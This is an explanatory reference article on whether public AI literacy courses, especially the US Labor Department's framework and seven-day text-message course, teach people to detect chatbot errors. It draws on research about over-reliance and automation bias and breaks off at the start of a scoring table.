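# Do public AI literacy programs teach people to catch model errors?

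## Public AI literacy programs and the skill of catching errors

An AI literacy program is a course, curriculum or official framework that aims to teach people without technical training the basics of using AI and judging its output. Governments, AI companies, schools, universities and nonprofits run these programs, and many are free. In March 2026, the US Department of Labor launched a course for American workers that arrives entirely by text message and takes ten minutes a day for seven days. Every adult in Britain can take free courses made by companies, the shortest of which takes under 20 minutes. The UK government set a target of 10 million workers by 2030 in its January 2026 press release, *Free AI training for all*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offers an introductory course of 60 to 75 minutes to anyone with a ChatGPT account. Google says its course teaches the essentials in under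 five hours, and charges $49 a month for it in the US and Canada after a free week. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, built its *AI Fluency* course with two professors and estimates that it takes three hours on the teaching platform Coursera.

Some nonprofits offer company courses to the public. Goodwill of the Heartland, a US charity, signs people up for Google trainings that take about six hours each and require no experience (*Level Up Your Life. Start with Google's AI Learning Track*). For schools, UNESCO published a framework in 2024 that lists what pupils should be able to do, and the OECD and the European Commission published another in 2026. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that such frameworks do not by themselves measure whether anyone can do what they list.

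The programs deal mainly with chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on enormous amounts of text and write an answer word by word, each time picking a likely next word. The instructions and context that a user types in are the prompt, and writing them well is called prompting. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's examples include wrong dates and definitions, as well as fabricated quotes, studies and citations. Models can also make mistakes that few people would call hallucinations, such as leaving an important clause out of a summary, and a careful user has to catch those too.

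### Why "check the output" asks for a lot

OpenAI puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item of December 2026 that cites Bloomberg. People who ask a chatbot about a tax form or a rash usually have no editor or second reader, so they have to catch wrong answers themselves. The companies and governments behind the programs agree. OpenAI advises users to verify important information from reliable sources. The Labor Department's AI literacy framework of February 2026 has five content areas, according to a summary by SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. One is evaluating outputs for accuracy, and another is directing AI with clear prompts.

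The advice is sound, but it doesn't teach the skill needed to follow it. Peh and colleagues, who design tests of how well people work with an AI assistant, note that a person can know that models hallucinate and still miss a hallucination in their own work under time pressure. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain part of the difficulty, which is that a model states fabrications in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, so the wording gives the reader little warning. They had three language models label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found that reports of people relying on AI without adequate checking increased as AI spread. Press reports are a poor guide to how often ordinary users make this mistake, so the finding is better evidence of the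 kind of failure than of its frequency.

Better models may not remove the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that as systems improve, their remaining errors become more convincing and harder to detect, while law and custom will still require a person to oversee the result.

### Five steps

Catching an error takes several different abilities. It helps to split them into five steps:

1. Knowing that outputs can be wrong, including outputs that read well.
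2. Deciding which outputs to check, and which claims inside them.
3. Finding the error, which means noticing that something in particular is wrong and where.
4. Confirming it against a source that does not depend on the model.
5. Acting on it, by correcting the output, discarding it or asking someone who knows.

A person can manage four of these and still pass on a false statement. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the lawyers who unknowingly filed a court brief with six nonexistent cases that an LLM had made up. Knowing that models fabricate sources might have put those lawyers on guard. But nobody looks up every sentence of a long brief, so they would also have had to recognize that citations are the part a model is apt to invent and a reader can check quickly. The university course described in *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) treats this kind of judgment,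 knowing when outputs are reliable and when they need verification or correction, as a separate skill from operating the tools.

Readers can spot some errors on the page, such as a sum that does not add up or a date that contradicts one two lines earlier, and then confirm them with a calculation or a lookup. An invented legal case can look exactly like a real one, and only a search in a legal database exposes it. In both situations, verification has to use something independent of the model, such as a source, a calculation or a test. Asking the same chatbot whether the case exists only produces another output from the model being checked.

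Researchers who define good use of AI include acting on a confirmed error, though this may seem to follow automatically from confirming it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses a formulation from earlier work, in which people must be able "to discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice and to act upon that discrimination."

### Measuring reliance

Reliance is what a person does with an AI's output, whereas trust is how the person feels about the system. Someone who distrusts a tool may still have to use it. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found several competing ways to measure it, but the basic definitions are simple. Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, measured as the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts. Under-reliance is rejecting correct output, measured as the share of correct outputs that a person rejects.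 Appropriate reliance is accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

Suppose, to take an invented case, that a chatbot gives a user 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 8 | 20 |

This user accepted 12 of the 20 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 60%, and rejected 8 of the 80 right answers, an under-reliance rate of 10%. The user decided correctly 80 times, by accepting 72 right answers and rejecting 8 wrong ones. Someone who accepted all 100 answers without reading them would also have decided correctly 80 times.

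Whether the checking helped depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The user rejected 8 wrong answers but also 8 right ones. If rejecting a right answer means spending a few minutes looking things up, and accepting a wrong one means losing a court case, the user is much better off for checking. If both mistakes are equally harmful, checking brought no net benefit.

The model's accuracy matters as much. If the chatbot improves until 90 of its 100 answers are right, and the user still accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the user accepts 81 right answers and rejects 4 wrong ones. That is 85 correct decisions, five fewer than someone who accepts everything. So as the model improves, a user whose checking skill stays the same can start to do worse than someone who accepts every answer, at least when accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are equally harmful.

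Discrimination is the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, as distinct from being more or less suspicious of all of them. To separate the two, Peh and colleagues treat checking as signal detection, a method from psychology that needs two rates. The hit rate *H* is the share of wrong outputs that the person catches, here 8 out of 20, or 0.40. The false-alarm rate *FA* is the share of right outputs that the person wrongly rejects, here 8 out of 80, or 0.10. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is then

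*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*FA*),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For this user *d′* is −0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.03. A person who rejected right and wrong answers at the same rate would score zero.

Suppose a stern warning about hallucinations makes the user warier but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The user might reject 14 of the 20 wrong answers and also 25 of the 80 right ones. Over-reliance has halved, from 60% to 30%, and the warning would look successful in a study that reported only that number. But under-reliance has tripled to 31%, correct decisions have fallen from 80 to 69, and *d′* is almost unchanged at 1.01. The warning has shifted the user's criterion, the level of suspicion at which they reject an answer.

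Experiments often leave out under-reliance. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 13 of the 22 studies reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance.

Counting acceptances has another weakness, which is that agreement need not be reliance. A user who already believed the wrong answer would have given it with or without the chatbot. To get around this, 20 of the 22 studies used a design in which people answer first, see the AI's advice and then answer again. That design allows further measures:

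- Relative AI reliance is how often people who started out wrong switch to the AI's right answer.
- Relative self-reliance is how often people who started out right keep their answer when the AI's is wrong.
- Agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the AI's advice, and switch fraction is the share that people change after seeing it. Neither takes account of whether the advice was correct.
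- Weight of advice applies to numerical estimates and records how far a person moves toward the AI's number.

All of these suit a system that recommends A or B better than they suit a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that an LLM's answer can be partly right, that users may keep one part of it and drop another, and that influence builds up over a conversation. Their remedies include controlled studies with planted errors, where the experimenter knows exactly which errors participants could catch.

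### The yardstick for programs

This reference assesses every program using its own yardstick and its own division into five steps. For each step, it rates the program at one of four levels.

A program states a skill when it tells learners to use it ("always verify important facts"). It shows the skill when it demonstrates it on a real or realistic output, for instance by looking up a false citation from a chatbot's answer in a library catalogue. Learners practise the skill when they use it themselves on an output they don't already know to be right or wrong. The top level is a test with feedback, in which the questions have known answers and the program tells learners whether they were right and why. The feedback must depend on what the learner answered, because a message that everyone receives is another form of stating.

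| Step | What a test with feedback looks like |
|---|---|
| Knowing | The learner predicts which requests a chatbot is likely to get wrong, then sees the correct answers explained. |
| Deciding | The learner picks the claims most worth checking in a long answer, and the teacher explains which ones mattered. |
| Finding | The learner marks the mistakes in several outputs, some with a planted error and some with none. |
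| Confirming | The learner looks a claim up outside the chatbot, and the teacher says whether the source settles it. |
| Acting | The learner corrects, discards or keeps an output, and the teacher marks the finished work. |

Finding errors is the step that needs the most preparation, because no one can mark an answer without knowing where the error is. The usual solution is a seeded-error exercise, in which the teacher plants a known mistake in an AI output for the learner to find. The exercise also has to include correct outputs, or a learner could get full marks by rejecting everything. For this reason, Peh and colleagues insist on measuring both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

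Two rules keep the marking consistent. A quiz question counts only toward the step it exercises, so a question about why models hallucinate counts only toward knowing. Prompting practice counts toward none of the five steps unless the learner also has to judge the reply.

In a hypothetical half-hour course, the lecturer warns that chatbots make things up, shows a fake quotation and searches for it in the book it supposedly came from, and tells learners to double-check anything important. The course ends with a multiple-choice question on the causes of hallucination, with an explanation of each wrong choice. By this measure, the course tests knowing with feedback, states deciding, and shows finding and confirming. It gets no mark for acting because nobody asks learners what to do with the quotation.

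## What experiments say a non-expert checker needs

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended what to do. Half of the 80 student volunteers had the computer, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who flew without it did better.

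Researchers in this field distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, the computer raises no alarm and the person relying on it misses the problem. In a commission error, the computer gives wrong advice and the person follows it. In 1996, Mosier and Skitka grouped the two as automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking and judging for oneself. Chatbot users can make both mistakes. The lawyers who filed a brief with six invented cases made a commission error. Someone who asks a chatbot for every deadline in a contract and doesn't notice that one is missing makes an omission error.

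Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss silent failures and to follow wrong directives. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. They also found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a system when other tasks compete for attention. But a course that halved the number of wrong answers people accept would be well worth taking, even if it didn't prevent automation bias entirely.

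### Training with real failures

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether people learn more from experiencing a computer aid's failure than from being warned that it can fail. In the experiment, 24 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft, and one was excluded for not following the instructions. When part of the system failed, the aid sounded an alarm, named the fault and proposed repairs. Students could check the aid at any time by clicking on readings such as tank levels and gas flows, each of which stayed on screen for ten seconds. They also had two small side tasks.

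The experiment took two four-hour sessions. In the first, students learned to find and repair faults by hand. In the second, they learned to use the aid, and the experimenters told all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid then handled all ten training faults correctly for half the students, but silently missed two of the ten for the other half. To make sure these students noticed, the experimenters had them write down every fault and told them after each 20-minute block how well they had done.

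The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Students who were only warned | Students who also met two misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first silent failure | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second silent failure | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | about three quarters | about three quarters |

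The warning alone left four out of five students unprepared for their first silent failure. After experiencing one, the students who had only been warned did nearly as well as those who had met failures in training. Meeting failures in training also led students to check more while nothing seemed wrong. They looked at about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the others.

The training did not remove commission errors. Overall, 74% of students ordered the wrong repair, and the two groups hardly differed. Most of those who did had checked too few readings, but a fifth had opened every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong and followed it anyway. During the nine faults before the aid's first failure, the students who later caught the false diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings, and the others at 49%.

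Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Those trainees later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they paid no more attention when the aid was silent. In both experiments, people became warier only of the function they had seen fail, so Bahner and colleagues recommend training with failures of every main function. If chatbot users learn in the same way, a lesson only about invented citations might do little to help them notice a wrong sum or a missing clause. The groups were small, though, and the test came straight after the training, so the experiments don't show how long the habit lasts.

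### Wrong answers from a chatbot

Chatbots are also hard to check because they give fluent reasons for their wrong answers. For *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people at the Wharton School and online. Participants solved puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Some could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The experimenters had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short rationale.

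In the first experiment, people with the chatbot consulted it on a little over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident than people without one, rating their confidence at 77 out of 100 compared with 65, even though about half the chatbot's answers were wrong.

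Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treating it as one's own judgment. They contrast it with using a calculator, where the person hands over one task and still does the reasoning. The behavior is clear in their data, but the explanation is less certain, because someone who accepts a wrong answer may have thought about it and found the rationale convincing.

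Their third experiment, with 450 online participants, tried to reduce the effect. Half the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they had asked for, against 20.0% in the control group, and rejected fewer right answers, 7.8% against 12.4%. These rates give a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 1.22, against about 0.31 in the control group, so these participants had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

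Even with pay and feedback, people solved only 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% of the puzzles they did without it. Because they received the pay and feedback together, the experiment cannot show whether the pay, the feedback or both helped.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested paying people for accuracy without giving them feedback. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the model got wrong almost every time. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 3%. When nobody was paid for accuracy, AI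 access lowered the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. In an experiment that also asked about confidence, AI access raised the average from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. People with AI gave fewer correct answers, so some of them must have abandoned answers they would have got right.

Participants in the paid groups earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for "I don't know." In the experiment that repeated these terms at every question, pay raised correct answers among people with AI access from 11% to 16%, and "I don't know" answers from 2% to 8%. People with the same pay and no AI answered 27% correctly and said "I don't know" to 41%. By these figures, participants lost an average of about 6 cents per question with AI and about half a cent without it.

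The two sets of experiments used different kinds of question, which may be part of why pay alone achieved so little. A puzzle contains everything needed to check the answer, so a motivated person can work it through. But reasoning can't reveal the color of a turtle in a film, so someone who doubts the chatbot has to remember the film, look it up or decline to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked things up. They also used a model that was nearly always wrong on their questions, so their results can't show how people behave with one that is usually right. The results also leave open whether teaching people how models fail would get them to say "I don't know" again, which trials of literacy teaching would need to test.

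### Whether knowing the subject helps

People who know a subject can check an answer against what they know. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps, using 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online. Everyone studied a short module on praising students well, then judged whether tutors' comments were good praise. In some rounds they saw a GPT-4 label, which the researchers set to be right on 16 of every 20 comments.

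With labels only, the tutors accepted 66.0% of the wrong labels and the online participants accepted 75.5%. Some of this was agreement rather than reliance on the AI, because on the same kind of comment without AI, the tutors were wrong 51.6% of the time and the online participants 53.6%. The wrong labels added about 14 percentage points to the tutors' error rate and about 22 to the online participants'.

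The tutors were more suspicious of the labels than the online participants were, but no better at telling right labels from wrong ones. Overall they judged 70.3% of the comments correctly and the online participants 74.2%, while accepting every label would have scored 80%. These figures imply that the tutors rejected about 21% of the right labels and the online participants about 13%. That puts *d′*, which measures how well each group told right labels from wrong ones, at about 0.41 for the tutors and 0.42 for the online participants. The tutors were also no better at the task itself, scoring 69.6% without AI against 71.4% for the online participants. The comparison therefore tests job experience more than measured skill. Trained consultants and physicians have also accepted wrong answers from AI.

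*Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025) looked at knowledge of the task more directly. Fifty students solved 14 programming problems with a chatbot that gave deliberately wrong advice on six of them. Students who rated their programming knowledge higher relied on the chatbot more appropriately (a correlation of 0.37), mainly because they rejected good advice less often (−0.44). Neither self-rated programming knowledge nor self-rated AI literacy, which covered understanding AI's risks and writing effective prompts, had a significant link with accepting bad advice. With only 50 students, the study could have missed a modest link, and people may misjudge their own literacy, but the result gives no reason to assume that someone who feels AI literate will catch more errors.

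### Why rare errors are hard to catch

In the Wharton experiments, the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Errors in everyday use are often much rarer, which makes checking harder. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 20 wrong, and a checker flags half of the wrong answers and a fifth of the right ones. The checker flags 10 wrong answers and 196 right ones. If the model were wrong half the time, most of the answers the same checker flagged would be wrong.

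| | Model wrong 20 times in 1,000 | Model wrong 200 times in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 10 | 100 |
| Right answers flagged | 196 | 160 |
| All flagged answers | 206 | 260 |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 5% | 38% |

If the checker discards every answer that looks suspicious, they lose 196 good answers along with 10 bad ones. If they look up each of those answers instead, at three minutes each, they spend more than ten hours, or about an hour per error found. Either way, they miss another 10 errors among the 794 answers that did not look suspicious.

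This also explains why people learn little about catching errors from ordinary use. Someone who reads ten answers a day from this model meets a wrong one about every five days and has an even chance of suspecting it. They also suspect about two answers a day, and 19 out of 20 of those suspicions are unfounded. A sensible person would conclude that checking is a waste of time. Lessons with planted errors change those odds, because learners meet several mistakes in an hour and find out about the ones they missed.

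A good rule can also find more errors than suspicion does, with less checking. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 answers cite a source, and 12 of the 20 errors are among them. Looking up all 100 finds two more errors than before with less than half the work. Real errors may not cluster so neatly, so a useful rule depends on knowing where a particular kind of model tends to make mistakes.

The rule should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. An hour of lookups per error may be well worth it for a tax return, but not for a film recommendation.

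### A short list of needs

Taken together, the experiments suggest that a lay overseer, a person who has to check AI output without special training in AI and often without expertise in the task, needs four things:

1. Experience of real errors, with feedback. Learners should meet several kinds of error, mixed with correct answers, and find out which ones they missed.
2. Subject knowledge or an independent source. Knowledge helps a person judge an answer on the page, and a source can settle a question that knowledge cannot.
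3. Time and a reason to check.
4. A rule for when to check, based on where errors are likely and how much harm they would do.

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. When these participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one only about 6% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than without the deadline. More of them rejected the chatbot's answer but then gave another wrong one. So rejecting a wrong answer helped little when people had no time to work out the puzzle themselves.

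It is harder to motivate people to check. In an experiment with airline-style cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but that comparison came from an after-the-fact analysis, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. The small payments in the film experiments also had little effect, so a course that simply tells people checking is important probably won't help much.

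A course can directly give people experience of errors and teach them the rule. It can also show them where to find reliable sources, though it can't make them knowledgeable in every subject they might ask a chatbot about. Employers and users mostly decide how much time there is for checking.

### Leaving the work to interfaces and models

The rival view is that people check so badly that the technology should compensate. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) describes both approaches. Developers can build interfaces that encourage users to pause or that signal when the AI is uncertain, and organizations can train people to recognize when they are surrendering their judgment. There is a good case for the interface, because it is there whenever someone uses the model and reaches people who never take a course, and because the Berlin training did not reduce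 commission errors.

One version of this view relies on better models explaining their answers well enough for users to spot the mistakes. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures error verifiability, or how well a model's justification helps a reader judge whether its answer is right. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to cases that are easy and hard to judge without the justification, so someone who accepts everything scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

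Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on mathematical and factual questions, and the most accurate tended to have some of the lowest verifiability scores. Their scores were lower mainly on wrong answers, where a reader most needs help. The researchers also followed one small model, Tulu3.1-8B, through its training, looking at wrong answers to school mathematics problems that had fooled the judges when shown without a justification. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model's justifications let the judges catch 71.7% of these errors. That fell to 60.2% after a further stage that trained the model toward preferred answers. The researchers suggest that the extra fluency from this stage made the wrong justifications more convincing.

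Most of the judges in this study were language models, which the researchers compared with 19 students. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. With so few students, the drop could be chance, but there was no sign that the justifications helped. Stronger models have since come out, and these results may not hold for them.

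Rewording the justifications or adding carefully matched expressions of confidence did not reliably help either. New information did help. For mathematics, the researchers compared an answer with the model's other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to expose any conflict. For factual questions, they added the result of an outside fact-check. Comparing attempts is the weaker safeguard because a model can make the same mistake every time.

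People can also read too much into agreement, as Mishra, Holstein and colleagues found in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). They asked 240 people to judge whether a used car's asking price was reasonable or too high, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. The simplest interface showed only the overall advice. The richest also showed separate assessments based on the car's photographs and on its technical details, with an explanation for each.

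| | Simplest interface | Richest interface |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct decisions overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The richest interface led to more correct decisions mainly because people followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and it was right three times in four. Their sensitivity to whether the advice was right (*d′*) was very low and barely changed, from about 0.31 with the simplest interface to 0.38 with the richest. Anyone who followed all the advice would have scored 75%, better than any group in the study. Across all the interfaces, participants rejected right advice more than twice as often as wrong advice.

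Seeing separate assessments made people more willing to follow the advice when the two agreed. But the researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. When the assessments disagreed, seeing the conflict did not change people's decisions.

This is strong evidence against the idea that showing users more of an AI's reasoning will help them catch its errors. It is weaker evidence that interfaces in general can't help, because the design deliberately gave the agreement signal no value. An interface that supplied an outside fact-check would give users more useful information. Forcing people to stop and think before accepting an answer might also help, but Zhu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such measures reduced over-reliance without improving appropriate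 reliance.

Interfaces also can't easily reproduce the immediate feedback that Shaw and Nave's participants received along with their pay. When someone asks a chatbot a real question, there is usually no answer key to check the reply against, and a system that had one could simply give the right answer. A teacher can choose questions with known answers and immediately tell learners which errors they missed.

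## The US Labor Department's framework and text-message course

People can get this kind of feedback outside a classroom, because a short question and its reply fit on a phone screen. The US Department of Labor's text-message course includes daily quiz questions and follows a framework the department wrote for people who design AI training.

### The framework

The Department of Labor (2026) sent its AI Literacy Framework to state workforce agencies, job centers, community colleges and other training bodies on February 13. The guidance is voluntary. It expands a short list of topics in the Department of Labor's *Encouraging the Use of Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act Funding* (2025), which urged states to spend federal job-training money on AI skills. The framework has five content areas:

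1. Understand AI Principles: how AI produces its answers, and why a confident answer can be wrong.
2. Explore AI Uses: what workers can do with AI, such as drafting documents or organizing schedules.
3. Direct AI Effectively: how to give AI clear instructions and the right context.
4. Evaluate AI Outputs: how to judge whether a result is accurate, complete and fit for the task.
5. Use AI Responsibly: how to protect sensitive information, follow workplace rules and stay accountable for the result.

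Under the framework's seven principles for teaching this content, trainers should let people learn by using the tools, tie lessons to their jobs, build human skills such as judgment alongside AI skills, and address obstacles such as a lack of broadband. They should also offer routes to further learning, prepare the managers and counselors who support learners, and keep the material current.

The framework devotes a paragraph and five examples each to directing AI and evaluating its outputs. To direct AI, workers learn to supply background and relevant data, structure a request, avoid vague wording, and send follow-up prompts until the result is good enough. To evaluate outputs, the Department of Labor wants them to cross-check claims against trusted sources, check whether the output answers the whole question, and spot missing steps, flawed logic and faulty assumptions. They should also ask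 whether the result serves its purpose and use their own expertise to decide whether to revise it.

These skills cover finding, confirming and acting, three of the five steps in catching an error. The framework covers the other two elsewhere. It mentions hallucinations under AI principles, and under responsible use it advises more scrutiny when the stakes are higher. Its list of what people should be able to do therefore includes all five steps.

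To teach prompting, the department recommends exercises with different types of prompt, including poorly written ones, so that workers see how wording changes the result. It recommends nothing equivalent for faulty outputs. Its seven principles come with 35 examples of how to deliver training, none of which has learners look for a mistake that the teacher knows is there.

The department's closest example to an exercise with known errors is a side-by-side comparison, in which people compare AI-generated work with a human's work or their own earlier work. That can build judgment, especially when workers already do the task well. But the two versions will differ in many harmless ways, and without a known error nobody can tell learners whether they missed one. The department also encourages training providers to include exercises that build judgment about AI outputs and to give real-time feedback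 on those outputs, but it doesn't describe what such an exercise would contain. A provider could easily add planted errors to the exercises or the feedback. A provider who followed only the department's examples would give learners bad prompts to fix but no bad answers.

The one-page summary of the Department of Labor's *AI Literacy Framework* further blurs the line between prompting and evaluation by listing learning to "iterate on AI outputs" under evaluation. Iterating means sending follow-up prompts until the reply improves. This skill is useful, but it is a form of prompting, and the model that made the mistake also writes the revision.

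In GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOL Framework Prepares Workers for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amanda Bickerstaff, who runs the nonprofit AI for Education, praised the framework's emphasis on human skills and on how people build them.

### Seven days of messages

The department launched "Make America AI-Ready" on March 24 with Arist, an education technology company. Anyone can enroll by texting READY to 20202. The department designed the course for Americans who may be "a little fearful of or unsure about AI," according to Axios' *Labor Department launches AI literacy course* (2026). A MeriTalk reporter who signed up was told on the first day that learners would be taught to give AI clear instructions, judge its output quickly, and know when to do a job themselves.

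Castleman, Hafferty and colleagues published the text of all seven lessons and their assessment in *Make America AI Ready*, on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy.

Day 1 describes AI as a system that finds patterns in data and makes predictions, and warns that it can sound confident when it is completely wrong. Learners choose the best reply to a friend who thinks AI is always right, then pick out an example of generative AI, which produces new text or images. The day's challenge is a Google game in which AI guesses what the player is drawing.

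Day 2 covers how AI learns and introduces hallucination. Learners read that AI may invent a statistic or cite sources that don't exist, and they answer a question about why this happens. In another question, a coworker submits an AI-written report without reading it, and the report contains a made-up statistic. Learners have to say whether the tool, the company that made it, or the coworker is responsible.

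Days 3 and 4 cover prompting. A vague request can produce something the user didn't want, so a strong prompt states a goal, some context and what the result should look like. In two questions, learners pick the best of three prompts. The last question on Day 4 gives them a weak prompt, "Write a workout plan," and asks for one way to improve it. A sample answer is a request for a four-day beginner's plan with 20-minute exercises to do at home.

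Day 5 covers five roles for AI, from drafting emails to weighing options. One question describes a detailed, confident AI answer about a medical symptom. The correct response is to use it to learn and to prepare questions, but to see a doctor for decisions. Ignoring the answer and simply following it are both wrong. A question on Day 7 also treats it as a mistake to give up on AI because it might be wrong. These questions are a strength of the course because they guard against under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

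Day 6 is the lesson on checking. It contains a four-point checklist:

- Accuracy: verify facts, names, statistics and anything you'd hate to get wrong.
- Completeness: compare the reply with your prompt, and tell the AI what to add if something is missing.
- Relevance: adapt the reply to your goal and ignore what doesn't apply.
- Soundness: watch for advice that sounds smart but "falls apart in real life."

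The first point is the most useful because it names kinds of claims worth looking up. The second catches only some omissions. Comparing a reply with the prompt shows whether the AI skipped part of the request, but someone who asked for a summary of a lease has to go back to the lease to learn that a clause is missing. Judging soundness depends on what the reader already knows about the subject. Someone who has never done a home repair is unlikely to recognize repair advice that would fail.

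The lesson also contains the course's best-known example. Someone asks ChatGPT for the best Mexican food nearby, goes there and finds a nail salon. Learners have to say what happened, and the correct answer is that ChatGPT's training data stopped before the restaurant closed. The example is a good argument for the lesson's advice to verify opening hours, locations and prices every time. The explanation doesn't apply if the chatbot searched the web, an exception that learners read about on Day 2. The advice still applies in that case, because the chatbot can repeat an outdated web page.

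Day 7 adds a rule for how much to check. For brainstorming or meal planning, imperfect output does no real harm. For work emails and presentations, the learner should review the output before using it. For medical, legal, financial or safety decisions, AI can help explore the options, but the learner should always verify.

This rule covers how much harm an error would do, and the previous day's list of facts, names and prices covers where errors are likely. Together they make a sensible guide to when to check, but the course teaches them on different days, and learners never have to apply them to an actual answer. Someone with a ten-page legal document still has to work out which sentences to look up first.

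### Counting the questions

The course has 21 quiz items, including a poll with no right answer and the open-ended question about the workout plan.

| Day | Subject | Items | Prompting | Fallibility, checking or responsibility | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What AI is | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | How AI learns | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Talking to AI | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Parts of a prompt | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
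| 5 | Uses of AI | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | Evaluating output | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | Responsible use | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Another reader might move one or two items between columns. The bakery question on Day 5 counts here as "other," though it involves revising an output. Its answer is that the owner should add personal details to a generic AI-written post. Even the lesson on evaluating output includes a question whose answer is a better prompt. In that question, AI has planned a week of dinners with ingredients the learner doesn't have, and the learner should list what is in the kitchen and tell the AI to use it.

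By this count, the course gives prompting and checking roughly equal attention. Learners practice prompting by comparing good and bad examples and repairing a bad one, whereas the checking exercises have them answer questions about checking.

None of the 21 items shows learners an AI's answer and asks them to find what is wrong with it. Whenever a question involves a faulty output, the wording identifies the fault, so learners don't have to do the hardest step, which is noticing the error. In these questions, learners read that a report contains a made-up statistic, that a restaurant is now a nail salon, or that the dinners need ingredients they don't have.

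### How the course scores

One exercise does involve checking a chatbot's answers. The Day 6 challenge has learners ask for the best restaurants in their area, then "redirect, fill gaps, clarify, tighten, and fact-check the results." Restaurants are a good subject for this because most people know their neighborhood well enough to notice a place that has closed, and they can call to confirm. But fact-checking comes only at the end of an instruction that is otherwise about prompting, and learners get no answer key. Someone who noticed only one of three closed restaurants on their list would not learn from the course about the other two.

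On the yardstick of five steps and four levels (stating, showing, practising, and testing with feedback), the course scores as follows.

| Step | Level | Basis |
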